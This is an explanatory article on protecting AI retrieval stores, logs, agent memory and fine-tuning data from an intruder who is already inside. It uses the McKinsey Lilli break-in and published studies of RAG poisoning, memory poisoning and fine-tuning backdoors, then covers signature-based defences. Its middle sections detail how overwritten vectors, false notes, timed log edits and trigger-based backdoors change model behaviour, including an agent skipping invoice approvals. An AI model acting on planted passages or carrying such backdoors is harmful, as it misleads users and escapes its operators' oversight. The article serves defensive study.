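# Protecting retrieval stores, logs and fine-tuning data after an intruder is already inside

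## What an intruder in an AI deployment can change

Organisations that run AI systems usually connect them to their own records, commonly through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, software searches a document store for related passages and adds them to the prompt, the text that a language model reads before it answers. The organisation normally also logs the conversations, and some organisations train the model further on examples drawn from those logs. An intruder who can write to the document store, the logs or the training examples can therefore change how the system behaves without touching its code. Tampering here means any unauthorised addition, edit or deletion by such an intruder. Defending against it requires a lot of ordinary database security, plus some newer methods for data that people don't normally read, such as the lists of numbers that determine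 which passages a search returns.

### The Lilli case

The consulting firm McKinsey & Company launched its internal AI platform, Lilli, in 2023 for a workforce of more than 43,000. On 28 February 2026, an autonomous AI agent built by CodeWall, a security-testing start-up, broke into Lilli with no password or inside knowledge. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* is the main account of the break-in. The agent found public documentation for over 200 endpoints (addresses where the platform accepts requests from other software), 22 of which required no login. One of these wrote users' searches to a database. Its code handled the search terms safely but inserted the names of the data fields directly into the database command, so anyone who sent a request with an altered field name could run their own commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the oldest in web software.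 According to CodeWall, the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours.

CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 3.68 million passages of McKinsey's documents prepared for retrieval, and 95 configurations, which included both model settings and system prompts. A system prompt is the standing instruction sent to the model with every question, telling it how to answer and what to refuse. Some later accounts, including Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), report 95 writable system prompts instead of 95 configurations.

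McKinsey confirmed the flaw, but what an attacker could have done with it is less certain. CodeWall wrote that someone with this access could have rewritten Lilli's prompts with a single command, but did not report rewriting any itself. It said that anyone could read the database holding the retrieval passages, but did not specifically say that the agent could alter them. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), found the vulnerability credible but the claims about its scope under-evidenced. He pointed out that CodeWall had published no screenshots or working attack code, and had not distinguished between the data an intruder could reach, the data the agent opened and the data it took away.

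McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that the firm fixed the flaw within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. That finding covers whether anyone read the data. McKinsey did not say whether anyone had altered a prompt or a passage, though nobody has reported that anyone did. Wharton advises firms to ask after an exposure whether any model behaviour changed, and answering that takes different evidence from working out who saw the data.

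CodeWall also claimed that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian thought this too absolute, and he seems to be right, since a database can keep an audit log of every change and a configuration can have a version history. It is not publicly known whether Lilli had either.

### From a document to an answer

In early 2025, Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, described Lilli's design to The Stack in enough detail to follow one document through it. Suppose the document is a report on hospital costs.

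The report starts as a file. Ingestion software extracts the text and splits it into chunks, passages of perhaps a few paragraphs that the system stores and retrieves as units. If an intruder edits the file before this step, the false text carries through to everything downstream, and the edit looks like an ordinary revision.

The chunks in the database are copies, so an intruder can edit them without changing the source files. Lilli's answers cite the source documents, so a consultant who opened the cited report would find the correct figure and might notice the mismatch, but one who recognized the report and didn't open it would miss the error. Each chunk also has metadata, such as its title and the location of its source file, and in Lilli a language model writes some of it to help the search. An intruder who changes the metadata can alter which questions a chunk matches, or which document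 is cited as the source of a false statement.

Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The same model turns the user's question into a vector $q$, and the software looks for chunks whose vectors $v$ point in nearly the same direction. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score}(q,v)=\frac{q\cdot v}{\|q\|\,\|v\|}$$

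Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what an intruder can do. Suppose the question's vector is (1, 0), chunk A's is (0.9, 0.1) and chunk B's is (0.1, 0.9). A scores about 0.99 and B about 0.11, so the search returns A. If an intruder overwrites B's vector with (1, 0), B scores 1 and comes first. An intruder can also hide A from searches that should return it by giving it a vector that points in an unrelated direction. Neither change alters the text, so a person proofreading it would find nothing wrong.

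The index lets the software find nearby vectors without comparing the question with millions of chunks one at a time. If an intruder deletes a chunk's index entry, vector search can't find the chunk, even though its text and vector are still in the database. Lilli combines vector search with keyword search, so an intruder might have to tamper with both to hide a chunk. A second model then re-ranks the results, and a filter checks their relevance. Anyone who can write to the settings for either step can change which results get through.

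Finally, the software assembles the prompt from the system prompt, the surviving chunks and the question, and the model writes its answer. A changed system prompt affects every answer, while a changed chunk affects only answers to questions that retrieve it. The system prompt is therefore the more powerful target, but it is also much easier to check. An employee could read 95 configurations in a few days, but 3.68 million chunks are too many to read.

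### From a conversation to an updated model

The second route runs through the logs. When the model has answered, the software typically records the question, the answer, the time and the user, and perhaps a rating if the user clicked on one. Writing about an exposure of customer chats at Sears Home Services, Wharton noted the practice of logging every interaction for training or quality purposes. (The configurations that CodeWall found at McKinsey mentioned fine-tuned models, but nothing public shows that McKinsey trained them on Lilli's chats.)

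Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. Each example usually pairs an input with the output the organisation wants. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the wanted outputs more likely. A script might build the examples from logs by selecting highly rated conversations, removing personal details and converting the conversations into pairs. The organisation then trains the model, tests the new version and puts it into service.

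An intruder has several places to write along this route:

- In the log, a changed answer becomes something for the model to imitate.
- A changed rating leaves the text alone but promotes a bad conversation into the training set, or keeps a good one out.
- In the finished file of examples, a change made after the last human review goes into training with nobody having looked at it.

A false chunk in the retrieval store can affect the next question somebody asks, but a false log entry doesn't affect the model until the next training run, which could be months away. By then the intruder may have left. Deleting the entry after the training run doesn't repair the model, because the weights have already changed.

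An intruder can also try to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might assess suppliers sensibly but recommend one particular company whenever the question includes a certain product code. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the code, so the model would pass them. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE, covers backdoors of this kind and notes that an attacker may poison the data after gaining access to the system.

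Logs also record who did what, so an intruder who can rewrite them may be able to use the same access to change the future model and remove the evidence of the break-in.

### What the intruder holds

How much a defender can still trust depends on which credentials and machines the intruder controls. A defender can detect some changes with a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of data. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. A defender who recorded a chunk's hash last month can recompute it today to see whether the chunk has changed. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder with write access to both the chunk and the recorded hash can alter the chunk and replace the hash to match.

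A digital signature closes that gap. The signer uses a secret private key to produce a value tied to the exact data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. A valid signature means that someone with the private key approved the data and that it hasn't changed since, but it doesn't guarantee that the data is true.

An intruder might hold only a stolen database credential. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway, a program that passes requests from applications to model providers. The attackers read a database connection string from the running program and used it to copy tables of model configurations and access keys. Microsoft describes them only reading data, but an intruder whose stolen credential allows writing can also edit chunks, metadata and vectors in place. This intruder still cannot produce a valid signature, and a log on a separate machine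 may have recorded the connection.

Control of the ingestion pipeline is worse, because the false text goes in before the checks begin. In a second case from Microsoft, attackers altered the startup code of RAGFlow, a document-processing and retrieval platform, to load their own code. They then captured the keys that administrators entered for model providers. Code running there might also be able to change a document after the pipeline reads it but before it is stored. The chunk, its vector and its hash would then all agree, because the pipeline would have computed the vector and hash from the altered text. To catch the change, a defender would need the source file or a signature made before ingestion.

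An intruder who has the signing key can make altered data pass the signature check. If the pipeline signs data automatically, an intruder who controls the pipeline can get signatures without seeing the key, but only until the defender removes their access. A copied key keeps working elsewhere until the defender sets every program that checks signatures to reject it. Even then, someone has to decide which older signatures to trust.

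An intruder with administrator access to everything, including the logs, can change the data, replace the hashes, sign the result and delete the log entries. No record inside that environment is then reliable evidence. The defender needs a copy or record that the intruder could not reach, such as an offline backup or a log held by another organisation.

Intruders also move between these levels. In Microsoft's third case, the attackers got into Kestra, a tool for running automated workflows. From there they queried the control channel for the other software containers on the same machine, through which they could read those containers' settings. Such settings often include passwords and keys.

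### How an intruder differs from a poisoner on the public web

Much research on poisoned data concerns attackers with no access. They publish a web page, or buy an expired domain that a dataset still points to, and wait for someone else's software to collect the content. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers crafted text that enters a victim's database either through direct access or through abuse of the normal process for taking in documents.

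An outsider can generally only add material, and a planted page comes from an unfamiliar source and must compete with genuine pages in the search results. An intruder can change one number in a trusted report while keeping its author, date and citation, delete the passages that contradict the new number, and later restore the original and remove the traces from the logs. Locking the intruder out does not undo any of this. MITRE's full *ATLAS* catalogue (2026) treats poisoned training data as a means of persistence, which is a way to keep a foothold after the victim has restarted machines and changed passwords.

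If a company kept a copy of its store from before the break-in, it can compare the two versions and list every difference, without guessing which passages look suspicious. The list is complete only if the copy predates the intruder's first change. Defenders don't have this advantage with a suspicious web page, which they have to judge by its content because nobody has a certified clean copy of the public web. According to ig.technology, McKinsey said that Lilli's underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk. If so, the firm could have rebuilt the chunks from those files and compared them with the live ones. It couldn't have done the same for chat logs, which have no source files.

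### Whether it has happened

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an intruder altering a retrieval store, a log or a fine-tuning set to change an AI system's behaviour. The intruders in Microsoft's three cases wanted credentials, lasting access and free computing power, mostly for mining cryptocurrency. The cloud security company Wiz found similar aims when it ran decoy AI servers, including the vector database ChromaDB. Its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who stole keys and installed miners. In October 2026 the security company Sekoia reported that an intruder in its own decoy stole credentials and tried to use the decoy's AI agent for offensive work.

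MITRE grades the evidence for poisoning RAG stores as "demonstrated", according to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes data from MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "demonstrated" techniques as those that have worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" techniques as those that an attacker has used in a real incident.

This is only somewhat reassuring. Stolen keys and mined cryptocurrency bring in money immediately, so it is plausible that most criminals don't bother with anything subtler. But decoy servers are a poor place to look for tampering, because they have no real users whose decisions an attacker might want to influence. And a victim without hashes or old copies would probably never find a well-made edit to a chunk, let alone report it.

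The closest thing to a proven case of an intruder changing stored data is a test by researchers. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a database open to the whole internet behind Moltbook, a social network where AI agents read and answer each other's posts. Moltbook's first fixes, on 31 January 2026, stopped outsiders from reading the sensitive tables but still let them change posts. A Wiz researcher then rewrote a live post, including his name and a note that it was a disclosure test, and Moltbook blocked such changes early the next morning. Anyone else who had found the open database could have changed posts anonymously, and Wiz wrote that the exposure raised questions about the integrity of everything on the platform during that time.

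## How much tampering it takes to change an agent's behaviour

In published experiments, one false passage in a store of millions has often been enough to change a system's answer to a chosen question. Changing a model through its fine-tuning data usually took roughly 20 to 100 bad examples, though for many attacks that number barely grows with the size of the dataset. Researchers call such passages and examples poisoned items. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted.

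Most of these experiments assume an outsider who can only add a few items and can't see the rest of the data, so an intruder with database access would probably have to do less work than that outsider.

### Poisoned passages in a retrieval store

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard experiment, which used three public question-answering datasets with stores of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. The researchers picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each. They added five passages to the store per question. Each passage began with a copy of the question, so that the search would find it, then stated the wrong answer as fact in about 30 words. The system retrieved the five best matches for each question and gave them to the model.

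The attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three datasets when Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, and about as often with GPT-4. A larger store of 21 million Wikipedia passages made hardly any difference. A poisoned passage only has to outrank other passages about the same question, so millions of passages about other subjects don't make the attack harder.

The poisoned passages also had almost no effect on questions the attack did not target. Zou and colleagues tried 1,000 such questions, and poisoned passages turned up in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. A defender who checks a system by asking it ordinary questions would be very unlikely to notice the poisoning.

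The design favours the attack, though, because with five poisoned passages and five retrieved, the model usually received only false ones. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed only one poisoned passage per question, so the model would normally receive it alongside four genuine ones. Under that limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 69% of questions from the first dataset, depending on the model, while their own method, CorruptRAG, reached 85% to 97%. CorruptRAG's passage says that many outdated sources give the correct answer and that the latest data confirms the wrong one, which can lead the model to disregard the genuine passages. Such a passage might look ordinary in a company's store, where new policies do replace old ones.

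Zhang and colleagues also checked 50 questions in a clean store and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. An intruder who can delete chunks could therefore often remove most of the evidence for the right answer by deleting two or three, at least until lower-ranked chunks with that answer moved up. Neither experiment tested deleting a passage or changing a figure in a genuine one. Either could well be more effective than adding a passage, since an edited chunk already ranks well and cites a trusted source.

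### Newer models and agents

The models in those two experiments are now old. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) repeated the single-passage CorruptRAG attack on GPT-5-mini with 921 questions and varied the design of the system around the model. A plain system, which retrieves ten passages once and then answers, gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it got right when the store was clean. The rate fell to 24.4% for a recursive language model, which writes code to search and cross-check everything the store holds on the topic. Both designs answered about 92% of questions correctly without an attack.

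Korn also tried a debate among ten copies of the model, each given one passage. This design gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even with a clean store, which may be partly because Korn's version differed from the original.

Letting a model search repeatedly also seems to make the attack less effective. Zou and colleagues attacked an agent, a system in which the model works through a task in several steps and chooses its own actions. The agent could run several searches before it answered. Their five-passage attack still succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions in the three datasets, well below the rates for the simple system.

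A defender shouldn't rely on a test with a single published attack. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, compared five single-passage attacks on eight models from four vendors, and none was the strongest on every model. Their own attack, which names the correct answer and then denies it, did best on Mistral-7B, a small open model, while others did better on other models. They counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model that mentioned the wrong answer only to reject it would have counted as fooled. This may inflate the success rates against models that give long explanations.

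*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports attack success rates of 46.7% for GPT-5.3, 60.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% for Llama 4. All three are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 trials per model, so the ranking is unreliable. It is still fair to conclude that newer models resist more often than the older ones did and that none of these three is immune.

### Stored, retrieved and acted on

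A poisoned passage changes an answer only if it is in the store, the search returns it and the model relies on it. An intruder can meet the first two conditions more easily than an outsider can.

It is harder for outsiders to get a crafted document into the store intact than most experiments assume. *Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems don't index documents verbatim. Ingestion software might, for example, split the document so that the copied question lands in one chunk and the false answer in another. An intruder who writes directly to the table of chunks avoids this problem by deciding what each chunk contains.

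To change a model's answer, a planted passage must be retrieved and must then lead the model to the wrong answer. Zou and colleagues tested attacks that deliberately attempted only one of these steps. A passage that only repeated the question always reached the model, but produced the wrong answer just 3% of the time. A string of text optimised to force the wrong answer, with no attempt to match the question, was never retrieved.

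*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measured only the retrieval step. In keyword search, the copied question accounted for nearly all the damage to the rankings. In search by meaning and in a hybrid of the two, the text after the question also mattered. An outsider therefore has to write each passage with some care for it to rank well in every kind of search. An intruder who can write to the stored vectors can instead overwrite one, as in the chunk B example above.

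Once a malicious text has been retrieved, the attacker's remaining obstacle is getting the model to act on it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that a single optimised text, once retrieved, could consistently control a system's behaviour. In some tests, agents misused their tools or ran code, so the harm can go well beyond a wrong answer.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) reports mixed results from tests of AI security agents built on Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini. The agents read false write-ups about the security challenges they had to solve. In some tests they received the write-up directly, and in others they had to find it in a copy of a private knowledge base. The agents rejected some false claims even when they received them directly. When an attack failed in the full system, it was often because the agent had rejected the claim, not because the search had missed it.

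The effect of a false claim depended largely on whether the agent could find evidence against it. An agent that reads something false about a running server can query the server, but one that reads a false discount rate in an old contract may have nothing to check it against. Newer models had learned to resist some false claims but still had difficulty challenging others.

This suggests first protecting the passages that no other source would contradict if they were falsified, such as bank details, approval limits and internal policies. The experiments with public questions may understate the danger for these passages. A model's original training data probably included the answers to many public questions, which can counteract a false passage, but it did not include a company's private approval limits.

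### False entries in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks, such as what a user prefers or which approach worked last time. The software typically stores each note as text with an embedding vector and fetches similar notes at the start of a later task. This memory is in effect a retrieval store that the agent writes itself, so a false note has to meet the same conditions as a false chunk.

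An attacker can also change an agent's behaviour by poisoning very few entries in its long-term memory or document store. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentPoison, an attack by Chen and colleagues that succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, which would be fewer than five entries in a memory of 5,000.

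AgentPoison uses an optimised trigger, and Zhurekbay and colleagues note that attacks of this type need the attacker's words to appear in the user's request. That is hard for an outsider to arrange. An intruder who can read old requests may not need a special trigger, because they can write a false note that closely matches a task the agent performs every week. How well this works probably depends on the conditions in *Poisoned Playbooks*, whose false write-ups resemble notes from earlier tasks. Once an agent had one of these write-ups, the write-up could redirect its reasoning on a later challenge.

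Like chat logs, an agent's memory notes have no source files to compare them with. A false note can also lead the agent to write more misleading notes. Suppose an agent reads that invoices from one supplier need no second approval, pays one, and records that the payment went through without problems. If an administrator later deletes the original note, the second one still encourages the agent to skip the approval.

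### Fine-tuning data

Changing a model's weights takes more poisoned items than changing a retrieved passage, but fewer than researchers once assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For every size of model, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The larger datasets therefore did not offer the protection implied by much earlier work, which described poison as a percentage of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

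Few deployers train models from scratch, so the fine-tuning experiments in the same paper matter more here. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the attack worked. In a similar test, they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger. At all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000), the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Both models behaved almost normally when the trigger was absent.

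The paper fits a curve to the Llama results. If $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples, then

$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

The exponent shrinks rapidly towards zero as $\beta$ grows, so $n$ soon has little effect. By this formula, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples for a 50% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula only summarises these runs, and the paper warns that many other formulas could fit the same data.

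Training settings matter more than dataset size. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. With 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed to poison GPT-3.5-turbo from 90 to 20. A deployer who uses a high learning rate to get the most out of a small dataset also makes the model easier to poison.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold at about 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers for a filter to catch. The fine-tuned Llama models still went on to give harmful answers when the trigger appeared, while GPT-3.5 mostly wrote "Sure" and stopped.

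Some attacks depend on the share of training data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden bias towards a chosen subject and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A plausible reason these attacks differ from those that use a rare trigger is that every clean example slightly weakens a general attitude, whereas clean data doesn't contain the trigger and so never contradicts it.

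*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that the success rate of an attack on reasoning models rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% with 2% of the data poisoned. This doesn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, because both increase together in a dataset of fixed size.

For a deployer with a small dataset, the two results have different consequences:

- If the number matters, 50 poisoned examples are 5% of a dataset of 1,000 but only 0.05% of a dataset of 100,000. A reviewer who reads 100 examples at random from the small dataset will almost certainly come across at least one of them, though they might not recognise it. In the large dataset, the same reviewer would miss all 50 about 95% of the time.
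- If the share matters, a small dataset is cheaper to poison. An attack that needs 40% of the data takes 400 examples out of 1,000. An outside contributor might struggle to supply that many, but an intruder who can write to the finished file could replace them with a short script.

Either way, a small dataset isn't safe because it is small. Its main advantage is that people can realistically read all of it.

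### Mislabelled security alerts

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tested how mislabelled training data could affect a model that sorts security alerts. They created 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 harmless and 150 malicious, each with a user's name, a short description and a label. They then added about 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled harmless, and fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on the combined set.

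Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test set. After training on clean data, Llama had dismissed 20% of them and Qwen 71%, so Qwen was poor at catching them even without poisoning. On the ordinary validation alerts, both poisoned models scored 82.7%, which was worse than after clean training (96% for Llama and 86% for Qwen) but far better than before any fine-tuning (18.0% and 17.3%).

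The poisoned models may simply have labelled every alert harmless, rather than learning the targeted blind spot the paper describes. The original Qwen scored 17.3% and the poisoned models scored 82.7%, which add up to exactly 100%. These scores would result if 17.3% of the validation alerts were malicious, the original Qwen labelled everything malicious, and both poisoned models labelled everything harmless. The paper does not report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts from anyone other than Alice, so its results don't rule this out.

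If that is what happened, the 100 bad labels broke the classifier instead of hiding one user. That would be nearly as useful to an attacker, but a defender could easily catch it by testing the model on known malicious alerts from several users. Comparing the new model with one trained on a trusted older dataset would also have shown the drop in accuracy. A real attacker might get a narrower effect with better-chosen examples, and Souly and colleagues give good reason to think this is possible.

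### From an altered log to altered behaviour

The labels in that experiment were wrong from the start, but an intruder could produce the same training set by editing the verdicts in a log of past alerts. A log changes an agent's behaviour only when something reads it, and how much an intruder has to alter depends on what reads it.

An agent that investigates alerts may read log lines directly as evidence. If an intruder deletes the line that records their own login, the agent can reach the wrong conclusion even when its reasoning is sound. The intruder doesn't have to persuade the model of anything, and may need to delete only that one line.

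Other software turns logs into memory, for example by summarising each day's conversations into notes overnight. An intruder's changes then only have to be in place while the software reads the log. The intruder could change a conversation at 1:55, let the software summarise it at 2:00 and restore the original at 2:10. The log would then look correct, but the false note would be in the agent's memory. Correcting a log doesn't correct the notes unless the software also regenerates them.

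Suppose a script builds a training set from the 5% of logged conversations with the best ratings. An intruder who alters answers at random would have to change about 1,000 of them to get 50 into the set. If they could also change the ratings, they would need to alter only 50 conversations. The rating field therefore needs as much protection as the text.

Tampering could also spread from one store to another. If 50 people ask questions that retrieve the same false chunk, the logs will contain up to 50 wrong answers, and users who don't notice the error may rate them highly. A training script could then pick up dozens of bad examples from a single edit, and deleting the chunk would not remove them. This is a prediction based on the separate results above, since the experiments did not test the whole chain.

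### Which store to protect first

Most organisations should probably protect the retrieval store and any agent memory first. One changed item can be enough to alter an agent's behaviour, the change takes effect at the next matching question, and there are far too many items for people to read. Fine-tuning data is less exposed between training runs and much easier to protect, since it can be a single file that someone approves and freezes. It should take priority when a training run is close, because a mistake there is the hardest to undo. A log needs at least as much protection as any system that uses its contents.

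Later training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero by training the Llama model on many more clean examples. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples that taught the opposite behaviour cut the rate to below 30%, but a defender can write such examples only if they know or guess what the backdoor does. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors in larger models were more likely to survive further training.

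| Store | Smallest effective change measured | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | One added passage per targeted question: 85–97% success among 2.7 million passages (Zhang and colleagues), 81.9% on GPT-5-mini in a plain system (Korn) | From the next matching question until someone removes the passage |
| Agent memory | Less than 0.1% of entries, with a trigger in the request: over 80% success (AgentPoison) | Until someone removes the entry and any later notes based on it |
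| Fine-tuning data | 50–90 examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000: over 80% success; 20 examples at a high learning rate (Souly and colleagues) | From the next training run; stays in the weights after the examples are deleted, though later clean training can weaken it |
| Logs that feed training | About 100 mislabelled alerts in a set of 1,100: every test alert from one user dismissed; smaller numbers not tested (Karlsen and Eilertsen) | As for fine-tuning data; the altered log also affects later training runs until someone corrects it |

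## Signing data and recording its origin

Nobody can read millions of passages, but software can use digital signatures to tell which ones the organisation approved. The organisation computes a hash of every item it approves, signs the hashes with a key that the intruder doesn't have, and sets its programs to reject any item that doesn't match a signed hash. The check doesn't depend on how suspicious a passage looks, so even a convincing forgery fails. However, an intruder who can use the signing key can make forgeries that pass.

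### Listing, hashing and describing the data

The procedure starts with an inventory of everything that shapes the system's answers. For a retrieval store, this includes the source files, chunks, metadata, embedding vectors, index settings and system prompts. For fine-tuning, it includes the examples, the script that selected them and the training settings. An intruder could exploit anything missing from the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined the common practice of signing some files, such as a model's weights, but not prompt templates and metadata. This didn't protect the model's behaviour, because an attacker could change it through the unsigned files. Signing the whole bundle and checking it whenever the model runs would have stopped the attack.

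Next, the defender hashes each chunk or training example, which requires a fixed rule for turning it into bytes. Computers can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look identical on screen but have different hashes, so a harmless conversion between them would set off a false alarm. The rule must also mark where each field ends. If a program just joined the fields, chunk 12 in version 3 and chunk 1 in version 23 would both begin with "123", and an intruder might be able to pass one off as the other. The hashed bytes should include the chunk's title, source and access permissions as well as its text. Otherwise, an intruder could attach a genuine passage to the wrong document without changing its hash.

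The defender then writes a provenance record for each processing step. Each record lists the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs, the program and its settings, the account that ran it and the time. For the report on hospital costs, one record would link the source file to its chunks. For a training set, one record might show that a script selected 10,000 of 200,000 logged conversations, and another that a named reviewer approved the resulting file. If someone edits the file after the review, its hash will no longer match the one in the reviewer's record.

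Each record should be signed and should contain the hashes of the earlier records it depends on, so that if an intruder replaces a record, the hashes in later records that depend on it will no longer match. Many organisations already use tracking software to keep a history of their training runs, but Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) of Intel Labs point out in *Atlas* that such tools typically don't authenticate what they store, so an intruder might be able to rewrite that history.

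### One signature for four million chunks

It is better to sign the whole collection at once than to sign each chunk separately. If each chunk has its own signature, an intruder could restore an old version of a chunk, or delete one, without making any signature invalid. Signing the root of a Merkle tree covers the whole collection and still lets a program check one chunk without reading the others.

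Take a store of four chunks, A, B, C and D. The software hashes each one to get $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and does the same with the results:

$$h_{ab}=H(a\,\|\,b),\qquad h_{cd}=H(c\,\|\,d),\qquad \text{root}=H(h_{ab}\,\|\,h_{cd})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means "joined to". The defender signs only the root. To prove that C belongs to the signed store, the software supplies $d$ and $h_{ab}$. The checking program hashes C, joins the result to $d$ and hashes them to get $h_{cd}$. It then joins $h_{ab}$ to $h_{cd}$, hashes them, and compares the result with the signed root. If an intruder has changed even a comma in C, every hash from C up to the root changes. To avoid detection, the intruder would need a different text with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one for SHA-256.

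A proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level halves the number of hashes. A store of 4 million chunks therefore needs

$$\lceil \log_2 4{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 22$$

hashes per proof. At 32 bytes each, that is 704 bytes. Without the tree, the checking program would need the full list of 4 million hashes, which takes up 128 megabytes. Doubling the store to 8 million chunks adds only one hash to each proof.

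Updates also take little computation. When an editor corrects a chunk, the software recomputes that chunk's hash and the 22 hashes above it, and the defender signs the new root. A company could sign a new root every night without rehashing the rest of the store.

### Checking before use

A signature has no effect unless a program checks it and stops if the check fails. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but operators have to set up the checks by hand on the systems that download and run the models.

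In a RAG system, the ingestion software should check each source file before indexing and accept it only if it has a valid signature from the person or department responsible for it. The system should check the chunks again at retrieval, just before they enter the prompt. For ten chunks, the proofs total about 7 kilobytes and the program computes 230 hashes, which takes far less time than the model needs to write an answer. This second check stops an intruder who has only a database credential, because they can't sign a new root.

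Retrieval checks cover only the chunks that the search returns, so they miss any chunk that an intruder has deleted or hidden from the search. To catch a deletion, the defender has to rebuild the whole tree from the live database at regular intervals and compare its root with the signed one. When a chunk fails a check, the software also needs to raise an alarm and replace the chunk with a clean copy. If it only dropped the chunk, an intruder could remove any passage from the answers by damaging one character of it.

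For fine-tuning, the check has to cover the data that the training program actually loads. If a program verifies a file at noon and training starts at one o'clock, an intruder has an hour to swap the file. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, closed this gap by hashing examples as they enter the memory of the graphics processor that trains the model. Training programs usually shuffle their data, which is awkward for a Merkle tree because its root depends on the order. Sentry instead uses a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of individual examples. For two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ with no examples in common,

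$$\text{LtHash}(S_1\cup S_2)=\text{LtHash}(S_1)+\text{LtHash}(S_2)$$

where the addition works like a clock, wrapping round at a fixed limit. The total is the same in any order. Sentry also keeps a separate total for each supplier of data, so it can check several suppliers' signatures even when their examples arrive mixed together. In tests on one image dataset and one text dataset, it ran up to 180 times faster than a conventional processor doing the same job.

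However, Sentry can't compare the total with the signature until it has loaded every example. By then the model may already have trained on altered data, in which case the defender has to throw that version away. Most deployers have much smaller fine-tuning sets and can simply copy the file to a machine the intruder can't write to, check it there and train from that copy.

### What the existing frameworks record

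Several frameworks cover parts of this procedure. Most were first made to protect software, and they differ in what a valid record shows.

| Framework | What a valid record shows |
|---|---|
| in-toto | The expected parties carried out each processing step, in the expected order |
| SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) | How a file was produced; the framework also grades how well the producer protects that process |
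| Sigstore | Which person or program signed a file, with an entry in a log that others can inspect |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | A whole set of files is unchanged since a particular signer approved it |
| Atlas | How a dataset or model descends from earlier ones, and what software ran at each step |

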